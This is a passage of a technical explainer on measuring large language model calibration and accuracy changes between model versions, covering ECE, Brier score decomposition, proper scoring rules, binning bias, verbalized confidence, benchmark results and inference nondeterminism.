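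Suppose a baseline model always gives the same answer to 70 of 100 questions, and its successor does so for 85. On the 15 questions that changed, the baseline was right half the time. The successor's accuracy is 7.5 points higher if it now always answers those 15 correctly, but 7.5 points lower if it always gives a wrong answer to each. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so the evaluator has to grade a sample of the questions on which agreement changed.

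Abstentions have to be counted separately, as in tests of logical consistency, because ten answers of "I don't know" have an entropy of 0. The temperature, the number of samples and the grouping method also have to be the same for both versions.

Low agreement limits accuracy when each question has only one right answer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent samples are both correct with probability p², so they agree with at least that probability. Average accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of the average probability of agreement. If average agreement falls from 0.81 to 0.49, the highest possible accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, but a fall from 0.98 to 0.96 lowers the limit by only about one point. A model whose samples always agree can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

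## What calibration means and how it is measured

Agreement among repeated answers is an indirect sign of how sure a model is. A model can also give its confidence directly, as a percentage in its reply or as a probability computed from its choice of words. If every answer has a confidence and a grade of right or wrong, an evaluator can check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

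A model is well calibrated if, for every confidence p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Calibration differs from accuracy and from discrimination, which is how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has perfect discrimination, but it is not well calibrated, because all the answers it gives with 98% confidence are wrong.

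Measuring calibration adds little work to most benchmarks, which already grade the answers. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the release documents of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who wants a calibration baseline usually has to measure it.

### Three versions of one model

Let cᵢ be the confidence of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are N answers, and their overall accuracy is a. Some measures first sort the answers into groups with equal or similar confidence. Group k has nₖ answers, a mean confidence of cₖ and an accuracy of aₖ.

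- Signed gap = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ), which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (nₖ/N) |cₖ − aₖ|, the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups.
- Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², the mean squared error of the confidences. Lower is better.
- AUROC, calculated as for semantic entropy, is here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

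Version A of a model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Version B gives half its answers 95% confidence and the rest 45%, and is right at those rates. Version C gives the same confidences as B but is right on only 85% of the first half and 35% of the second.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
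| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1475 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

B's advantage over A is that users can tell from its confidences which half of the answers to check, and only the Brier score and AUROC reflect this. When each of B's right answers is paired with each of its wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in 62% of pairs and the two tie in another 35%. Ties count as half, so B's AUROC is about 0.80.

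AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If version B gave 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 45%, its AUROC would not change, but its users would trust many answers that are wrong more than half the time.

A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, as in version B. Overconfidence puts points below the diagonal, as in version C, where both are ten percentage points too low. The method comes from weather forecasting. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces it to a 1920 table that compared forecast chances of rain with how often it rained.

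### What the Brier score contains

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. If each group contains answers with exactly the same confidence, then Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)², the penalty for miscalibration. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)², the credit for separating answers that are often right from answers that are often wrong.
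- Uncertainty = a(1 − a), which depends only on accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

| Part | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The Brier score rises by 0.04 from B to C. Only 0.01 of this comes from miscalibration, and the other 0.03 comes from accuracy moving closer to 50%.

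This makes the Brier score awkward to compare between versions with different accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% as its confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. That is better than five of the 15 models and the same as version C, which is right more than twice as often. A model that always gives its true accuracy as its confidence would improve its score from 0.25 to 0.1875 if its accuracy fell from 50% to 25%.

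A Brier score is therefore easier to interpret next to its uncertainty term. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecaster should score below that term, which means that resolution outweighs miscalibration. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score of 0.103, with accuracies of 76% and 83%. Their uncertainty terms are about 0.18 and 0.14, so Claude's confidences brought its score about 0.08 below its term, and Gemini's about 0.04 below. Gemini still matched Claude's score because its higher accuracy gave it a lower uncertainty term.

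### Honest confidences and proper scores

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its true estimate. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives confidence q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an answer of 70% and 0.25 for an answer of either 50% or 90%. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts.

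ECE is not proper. A model that can distinguish doubtful answers as well as version B could give 70% on every answer and keep an ECE of 0, but its confidences would no longer show which answers were doubtful. On a finite sample, replacing every confidence with the average usually lowers ECE. Overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another cancel out in the signed gap but add up in ECE, so ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap. Averaging leaves a single group, which reduces ECE to that minimum.

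A forecaster can get a much lower ECE by always giving the same probability than by giving the true ones. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster that gives each true probability never repeats a value, so without binning, every forecast forms its own group. The observed frequency in each group is either 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least 1/3, so the ECE is also at least 1/3. A forecaster that always gives 50% would have an ECE of about 0.01 on 1,000 events. Even one that always gives 55%, which is miscalibrated, would score about 0.05.

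Binning reduces this advantage but does not remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) finds that sampling error grows with the square root of the number of bins in use, so honest forecasts spread over ten bins have roughly three times the sampling error of a constant forecast.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure without this flaw. It splits the confidences at a random boundary, sums the errors (cᵢ − yᵢ) on each side, adds the squares of the two sums and divides by N². The score is the average over all possible boundaries. It is 0.0075 for version C and, apart from sampling noise, zero for A and B. The noise adds the same expected amount to the score whatever confidences the forecaster gives.

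The guarantee holds only when all forecasts come before any outcomes. A forecaster that learns the outcomes as it goes can adjust later forecasts to improve its calibration record. Suppose it forecasts a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin flips, and 54 land heads. If it then forecasts 50% for eight events that it knows will not happen, its record at 50% becomes 54 out of 108, which is perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can remove this incentive completely, though some make the possible gain tiny. Language models rarely see their grades during a test, so the problem matters more for forecasting systems that run continuously.

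### When accuracy falls and confidence does not

Suppose an update turns version B into version C, and accuracy falls by ten points while the confidences stay the same. The whole loss then appears as overconfidence. A user who acts on answers marked 95% without checking them now gets a wrong one 15% of the time instead of 5%.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish this update from a milder one. If the confidences had dropped to 85% and 35% along with the accuracy, ECE would have stayed at 0, and users would at least have had a warning. Calibration shows whether users can still rely on the confidences to decide which answers to check.

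However, it does not give an earlier warning of the decline. Mean confidence can be computed without grades, but it is 70% in both B and C. The evaluator has to grade the answers to compute the gap or the ECE, and accuracy on those answers has already fallen by the same ten points.

A decline in accuracy can also improve calibration. If a baseline model's average confidence is 70% and it is right 80% of the time, a successor that gives the same confidences but is right 70% of the time has no gap between average confidence and accuracy. This case is realistic because ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy alongside calibration, and the signed gap alongside ECE, because ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

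### Bins and small samples

When confidences take many values, computing ECE requires grouping them into bins, and the result depends on the bin boundaries. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence on half its answers and 99% on the other half, and is right 95% of the time on each half. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall into the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. With twenty, the two halves fall into different bins, each with a gap of 4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.04.

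*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of binning on ECE for GPT-5.2's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051. The answers and confidences were identical throughout, so changing the binning between two reports could make calibration appear to improve or worsen by more than a third.

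Small samples push ECE upward. Even in a perfectly calibrated group, the observed accuracy differs a little from the confidence by chance, and the absolute value turns every difference into a positive error. Version B has a true ECE of 0, but it would score about 0.04 on average on 100 answers and about 0.01 on 1,600. If the evaluator tested the baseline on the larger set and its successor on the smaller one, calibration would seem to have worsened even if the model had not changed.

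Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that ECE with 15 bins was consistently large on samples of 200. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models, because they have little real error to offset chance differences between confidence and accuracy. In a test of language models, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples from 771 questions. Mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure is too low, because samples of 500 from 771 questions share most of their questions.

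The bias can be corrected in several ways. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, using bins with equal numbers of answers reduced it. Another method is to estimate the bias and subtract it, which *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found helped most with many bins or few answers. The corrected figure can be slightly negative, but tests based on the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). When comparing two versions, the simplest precaution is to use the same questions and bins for both, although the bias can still differ somewhat if one version is better calibrated.

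### Confidences crowded near 100%

Language models tend to state their confidence using only a few round numbers. In the tests by Dai and Wang, the three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of responses, depending on the model. Most equal-width bins are then empty, and one or two values determine the ECE. Bins with equal numbers of responses have a different problem. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95% on about 41% of the MMLU questions, so ten such bins would split these identical values among at least four bins, and each bin's accuracy would depend on how the ties happened to be ordered. Giving each distinct value its own group avoids this, as long as rare values are pooled.

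A model's confidence can also be a poor signal despite a low ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by giving the same high confidence every time. If it always gives 99% and is right 96% of the time, its ECE is only 0.03, but it makes four times as many errors as its confidence implies. If its accuracy fell to 94%, errors would increase by half, while ECE would rise only to 0.05. For models this accurate, it helps to compare the expected number of errors with the actual number, which at 94% accuracy would be one and six per 100 answers.

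### Smoothed ECE

Tiny changes in confidence can also make ECE jump. If version A's confidences differed slightly for every answer, such as 70.001% and 70.002%, each answer would form its own group and the unbinned ECE would rise from 0 to 0.42. Binned ECE can jump in the same way when confidences lie close to a bin boundary.

Smoothed ECE, the method of Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with overlapping bell curves:

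1. Each answer has an error, yᵢ − cᵢ, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.
2. The method spreads this error over nearby confidences in a bell curve centered on cᵢ. Curves that would extend below 0 or above 1 fold back into the range.
3. It averages the curves, so that errors of opposite sign at similar confidences cancel.
4. The score is the total area between the averaged curve and zero, counting all area as positive.

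Widening the bell curves allows more cancellation, so the score falls or stays the same. The method uses the one width that equals the resulting score. The program finds this width by trial, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. Version C still scores 0.10 because its average errors all have the same sign. The model that gives 91% and 99% scores about 0.03, compared with 0 or 0.04 using bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved a bound that would keep version A's smoothed ECE at or below 0.02 if its confidences moved by at most 0.01 percentage points.

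The choice can affect a comparison of real models. On the questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had similar ECEs with ten bins, 0.069 and 0.086, but their smoothed scores were further apart, at 0.059 and 0.115. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECE under several binning schemes and a smoothed score with a range from repeatedly resampling the answers. A difference between versions that appears under only one scheme is weak evidence of a change.

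Smoothed ECE still requires graded answers, and small samples still make it noisy. It is not a proper scoring rule either, because replacing each answer's confidence with the average confidence can never raise it.

### Mixed subjects and harder questions

Binning and smoothing both pool answers from different subjects, so errors in one subject can hide errors in another. If a test has equal numbers of medical and historical questions, and a model gives 80% confidence on all of them but is right on 70% of the medical ones and 90% of the historical ones, its ECE is 0, even though it is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history. An update could cause both errors by making the model worse at medicine and better at history, without changing its overall accuracy. In practice, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident about spatial puzzles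 and slightly underconfident about facts it had no way of knowing. Calculating the gap for each subject exposes such errors but leaves fewer answers in each calculation. The signed gap is therefore a better choice here than ECE, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out in the signed gap but add up in ECE.

Harder questions can lower accuracy even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose version B gives its 95% answers to easy questions and its 45% answers to hard ones. If the share of easy questions falls from 50% to 30%, its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, just as in version C. But its mean confidence also falls to 60%, so the gap stays at zero. In this case, calibration distinguishes harder questions from a worse model, which accuracy alone can't do.

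That works only if confidence follows difficulty closely, and often it doesn't. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. If users of such a model moved from the easier problems to the harder ones, its overconfidence would grow sharply even though the model hadn't changed. The evaluator can check whether harder questions are the cause by running the baseline on them, because they would also widen the baseline's gap between confidence and accuracy.

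## How models express confidence and how reliable it is

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three sources of the confidence used to calculate a calibration score: the probabilities a model gives to its own words, the confidence it states in its reply, and behavior such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another.

| Source | What it measures | What the evaluator needs |
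|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favored this exact wording | Access to the probabilities, which many providers withhold |
| Verbalized confidence | The number a model writes when a prompt asks for one | Only the text |
| Behavior | Hedges, refusals and expressions of doubt | Only the text, and a way to classify it |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This needs no special prompt, but it measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in its meaning. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "It's Paris" 35%, the combined probability for the city is 95%.

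Word probabilities are also harder to interpret as confidence when a model reasons before answering. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is Paris, the word "Paris" has a probability close to 1 in the final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but customers of a hosted model can see them only if the provider returns them. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models do not, according to *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them only with reasoning switched off. An operator whose users get answers with reasoning would therefore be measuring a different configuration from the one those users see.

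### Stated confidence and hedging

Verbalized confidence works with almost any model, but the scores depend on the prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The prompts it proposed lowered every model's calibration error and spread the scores each model gave over a wider range. If an operator edits the prompt at the same time as the provider updates the model, either could cause a change in calibration.

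Models' preference for a few round numbers also affects metrics other than ECE. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave only eight different confidence values on one classification set, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Evaluators often plot how accuracy rises as they reject the least confident answers, and tied confidence values leave gaps in that curve. One confidence estimation method ranked first or last depending on whether the gaps were filled with steps or straight lines.

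Hedging is the confidence signal most users see, and people are more likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds sure. It is also the hardest signal to score, because words like "probably" have no agreed numerical value and an LLM judge has to interpret them. If a model hedges on every reply, users can't tell from the hedging which replies to check.

### Why a long answer has no single confidence

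Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. On average, 95% of the claims will be true, but the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. If the model reports 95% confidence in the biography, it is well calibrated if that figure means the share of claims that are true, but badly overconfident if it means the chance that the whole biography is true. Grading is ambiguous in the same way, because an evaluator could mark a biography with one wrong date as mostly right or as wrong.

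Token probabilities alone don't show how reliable an answer is. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 98%, the whole answer has a probability of about 2%, even if every sentence is true. Evaluators often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities to remove the effect of length, but this hides doubt about individual details. If 199 tokens are certain and one, in a date, has a probability of 10%, the geometric mean is still 98.9%. Scoring each claim separately avoids both problems but requires extracting and checking the claims.

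### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, a private test of verbalized confidence by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, avoids these difficulties by using short multiple-choice questions. It has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models are told to give a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each of the 15 models answered all 200 questions three times.

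| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated guessing | 0.1875 | 25% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
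| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Calibration can change sharply between versions with similar accuracy. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by 1.5 points while ECE halved. The Brier score fell by 0.046, and the rise in accuracy accounts for only about 0.008 of that through the uncertainty term. But a newer model is not always better. Flash-Lite, among the most recent Google models in the test, had by far the worst score.

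ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which averages 0.1875. Refusals therefore worsen a well-calibrated model's score and improve a badly calibrated one's. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and most refusals on the word questions concerned copyright, which is unrelated to confidence.

The human baseline comes from one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in one session with internet access and one minute per question. Allowing only for chance variation in a sample of that size, the 95% interval for the volunteer's accuracy is about 64% to 77%. Another person might also have been much better or worse at judging their own answers. Two models had slightly lower Brier scores than the volunteer, but a difference of 0.002 from one person's score does not show that they match people in general.

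### Later models and Humanity's Last Exam

Some newer models are still highly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on questions that required using evidence. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence across 123 answers was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. At that confidence it should have made about two errors, but it made 21. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

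A model can still rank much harder problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit excluded 13, and the model tried to resolve the other 87. Its predicted chances had an AUROC of 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though it had already left out problems it gave less than a 50% chance.

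Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark that reports calibration alongside accuracy. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, built it from 2,500 expert-level questions. Its calibration error is similar to ECE but takes the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. Scale AI published these figures for four OpenAI models in April 2025:

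| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 18.1% | 77% | 57 |
| o3, high effort | 20.3% | 55% | 34 |

The calibration errors are about as large as the differences between mean confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the miscalibration is overconfidence. o3 was only slightly more accurate than o4-mini but gave far more warning of its wrong answers.

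Calibration errors have since fallen, but partly just because models answer more questions correctly. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an error of 92 if it were right 8% of the time and an error of 45 if it were right 55% of the time. The most accurate model listed in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is right on 54.8% of the questions and has an error of 39, not much better than if it had always claimed 100% confidence. The next two models are almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their errors are 20 and 51.

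Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a calibration error of 51, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, but it tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. A model that does well on one set of questions may therefore do poorly on another.

The selection of questions also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary ones. The exam accepted a short-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On those 100 alone, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is zero. Later models played no part in the selection, but they are likely to make some of the same errors. Calibration error on this exam can be used to rank models, but it is a poor measure of how overconfident they are in everyday use.

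### What training does to calibration

The first stage of training rewards a model for giving high probability to the word that comes next. The usual penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its probabilities match real frequencies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe models at this stage as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes calibration worse even when it improves accuracy, as OpenAI documented in its GPT-4 technical report.

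A reward for right answers can produce this effect on its own. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, a model earns the most reward by always giving the first. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer toward 100%, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

The conversation format also adds to models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's.

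Developers can add a calibration term to the reward. One version is R = z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when the model states c = p, where it equals p², so the model also gets more reward for choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

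In practice, this reward fixes only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had lowered its average confidence without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Before such training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs, and it reinforces each value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so low values are rarely reinforced.

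Their remedy is a preliminary stage that teaches the model to use the whole range:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and its own grade. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one.
3. The training set includes equal numbers of responses at each target value.
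4. The model learns confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

With this stage first, five different reward methods produced better calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks, with comparable accuracy.

Cacioli shows that such training can easily fail. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its confidences had an AUROC of only 0.554. The first attempt to train it used only questions on which its most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. A second attempt, which was not planned in advance, also included questions on which that answer was wrong, and AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model then stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

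### The internal signal and the stated number

A model can contain more information about its errors than it expresses in words. In Cacioli's test of the original Gemma model, the spread of probabilities for the first token had an AUROC of 0.701. A probe of the model's internal activations reached 0.805 in its main configuration.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three small open models to find out why stated confidence doesn't match accuracy. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence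 directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they may appear. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result shows no special connection between the signals. The outputs of the two probes may still be correlated, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

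In other experiments, adding multiples of a confidence vector to the activations moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on MMLU from 48.5% down to 18.9% or up to 88.3%. In these runs, the model only rated its chances of solving the problems and did not try to solve them. Shifting the stated confidence to match the internal accuracy signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, but this correction requires access to the model's activations.

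The prompt also affected how closely the accuracy and confidence directions aligned in Qwen2.5-7B. A second pair of these directions had a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. ConfidenceBench also asks for the answer and the confidence together, yet Claude Opus 4.6 gave informative confidences there, so the finding may not apply to large models.

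### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched the release documents of nine model families and found no calibration results. They call the search an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. It also does not cover newer documents, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

System cards sometimes use "calibration" to mean a behavior rather than a measurement. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview lists calibration as part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The honesty tests in that summary cover hallucinations, false premises and pressure to give in. Such tests can show whether a model abstains when it should, but they don't measure whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

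Outside organizations fill part of the gap. Scale Labs gives a calibration error for 53 of its 55 entries, but not for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the one it marks as new. The Center for AI Safety includes miscalibration on the exam among the six tests in its Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Neither source measures how well a model is calibrated on a particular operator's questions.

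### Estimating accuracy without answers

If a model's average confidence equals its accuracy, an operator can estimate accuracy on live traffic without grading any outputs. This also works if the two differ by a constant amount, because the operator can correct for the gap. Suppose the baseline had 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy in tests. If average confidence on live traffic is now 86%, subtracting the 10-point gap gives an estimated accuracy of 76%.

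The method assumes that whatever caused the decline did not change the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If accuracy falls but average confidence does not, the loss appears entirely as overconfidence, and the estimate misses it.

Models' confidence may not fall enough when tasks get harder. For the model that Wang and colleagues trained with a calibration reward, average confidence fell only about a quarter as much as accuracy on the harder mathematics problems. When GPT-5.6 Sol's evidence was buried, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, but its average confidence barely reflected this, falling from 98.5% to 97.7%. The drop in accuracy amounts to five answers out of 123, so it could be chance.

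Changes to the model can break the assumption too. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often stayed confident on questions they had begun to get wrong, which would hide the decline. After Cacioli's second round of training, by contrast, average confidence fell from near the maximum to about 50% while accuracy fell by only 7.5 points, so an operator who subtracted the old gap from the model's confidence would have wrongly concluded that its accuracy had collapsed.

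After that training, Gemma's average confidence of about 50% matched its accuracy of 49.7% only because it gave 95% and 5% confidence equally often. Answers given with 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time and those given with 5% confidence 22.3% of the time, so overconfidence in the first group canceled underconfidence in the second. If easier questions raised the share of 95% answers to 80% and each group kept its accuracy, average confidence would be 77% and accuracy only 66%.

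Confidence is more dependable as a supplement to grading. The operator can grade a random sample of live answers, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy on that sample, and subtract it from the average confidence of all the traffic. On average, this gives the right accuracy even if calibration has changed completely, because it doesn't rely on a gap measured earlier.

The more informative the confidences are, the fewer answers the operator has to grade. With n graded answers and much more ungraded traffic, the variance of this estimate is about (Brier score − gap²)/n. Estimating accuracy by counting the right answers in the sample gives a variance of a(1 − a)/n, where a is the accuracy. On questions like those in ConfidenceBench, a(1 − a) is 0.182 for Claude Opus 4.6 and its Brier score is 0.103, so the operator could grade at least 43% fewer answers for the same precision.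 Using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidences would not reduce the number of answers to grade.

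## Telling a real decline from chance when two versions are compared

Two versions of a model rarely get the same score on a test, even if they are equally good. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a fall at least as large as the one observed. This probability is called the p-value, and by convention evaluators treat one below 5% as evidence of a real decline.

### Why an unchanged model changes its answers

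Besides the deliberate randomness in word choice, rounding can change a model's answers, even at temperature zero. Many models calculate in a 16-bit format called BF16, where neighboring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the result down to 1, then does the same after adding 0.0027.

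The order of addition can depend on other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software divides up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes research at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the calculation for a given batch is often perfectly repeatable. Answers vary because the same request lands in a different batch each time.

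Such tiny differences matter when two candidates for the next word are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The rest of the response then continued from a different word. Longer responses have more chances to diverge in this way. Yuan and colleagues also ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.2 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, and 1.0 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, these fell to 0 and 0.1.

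Operators can also prevent this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original version from Thinking Machines Lab. Significance tests would still be necessary even if answers were perfectly repeatable, because a changed version would get some questions right that the old one got wrong, and others wrong that it got right, and a different set of questions might have reversed the overall result.

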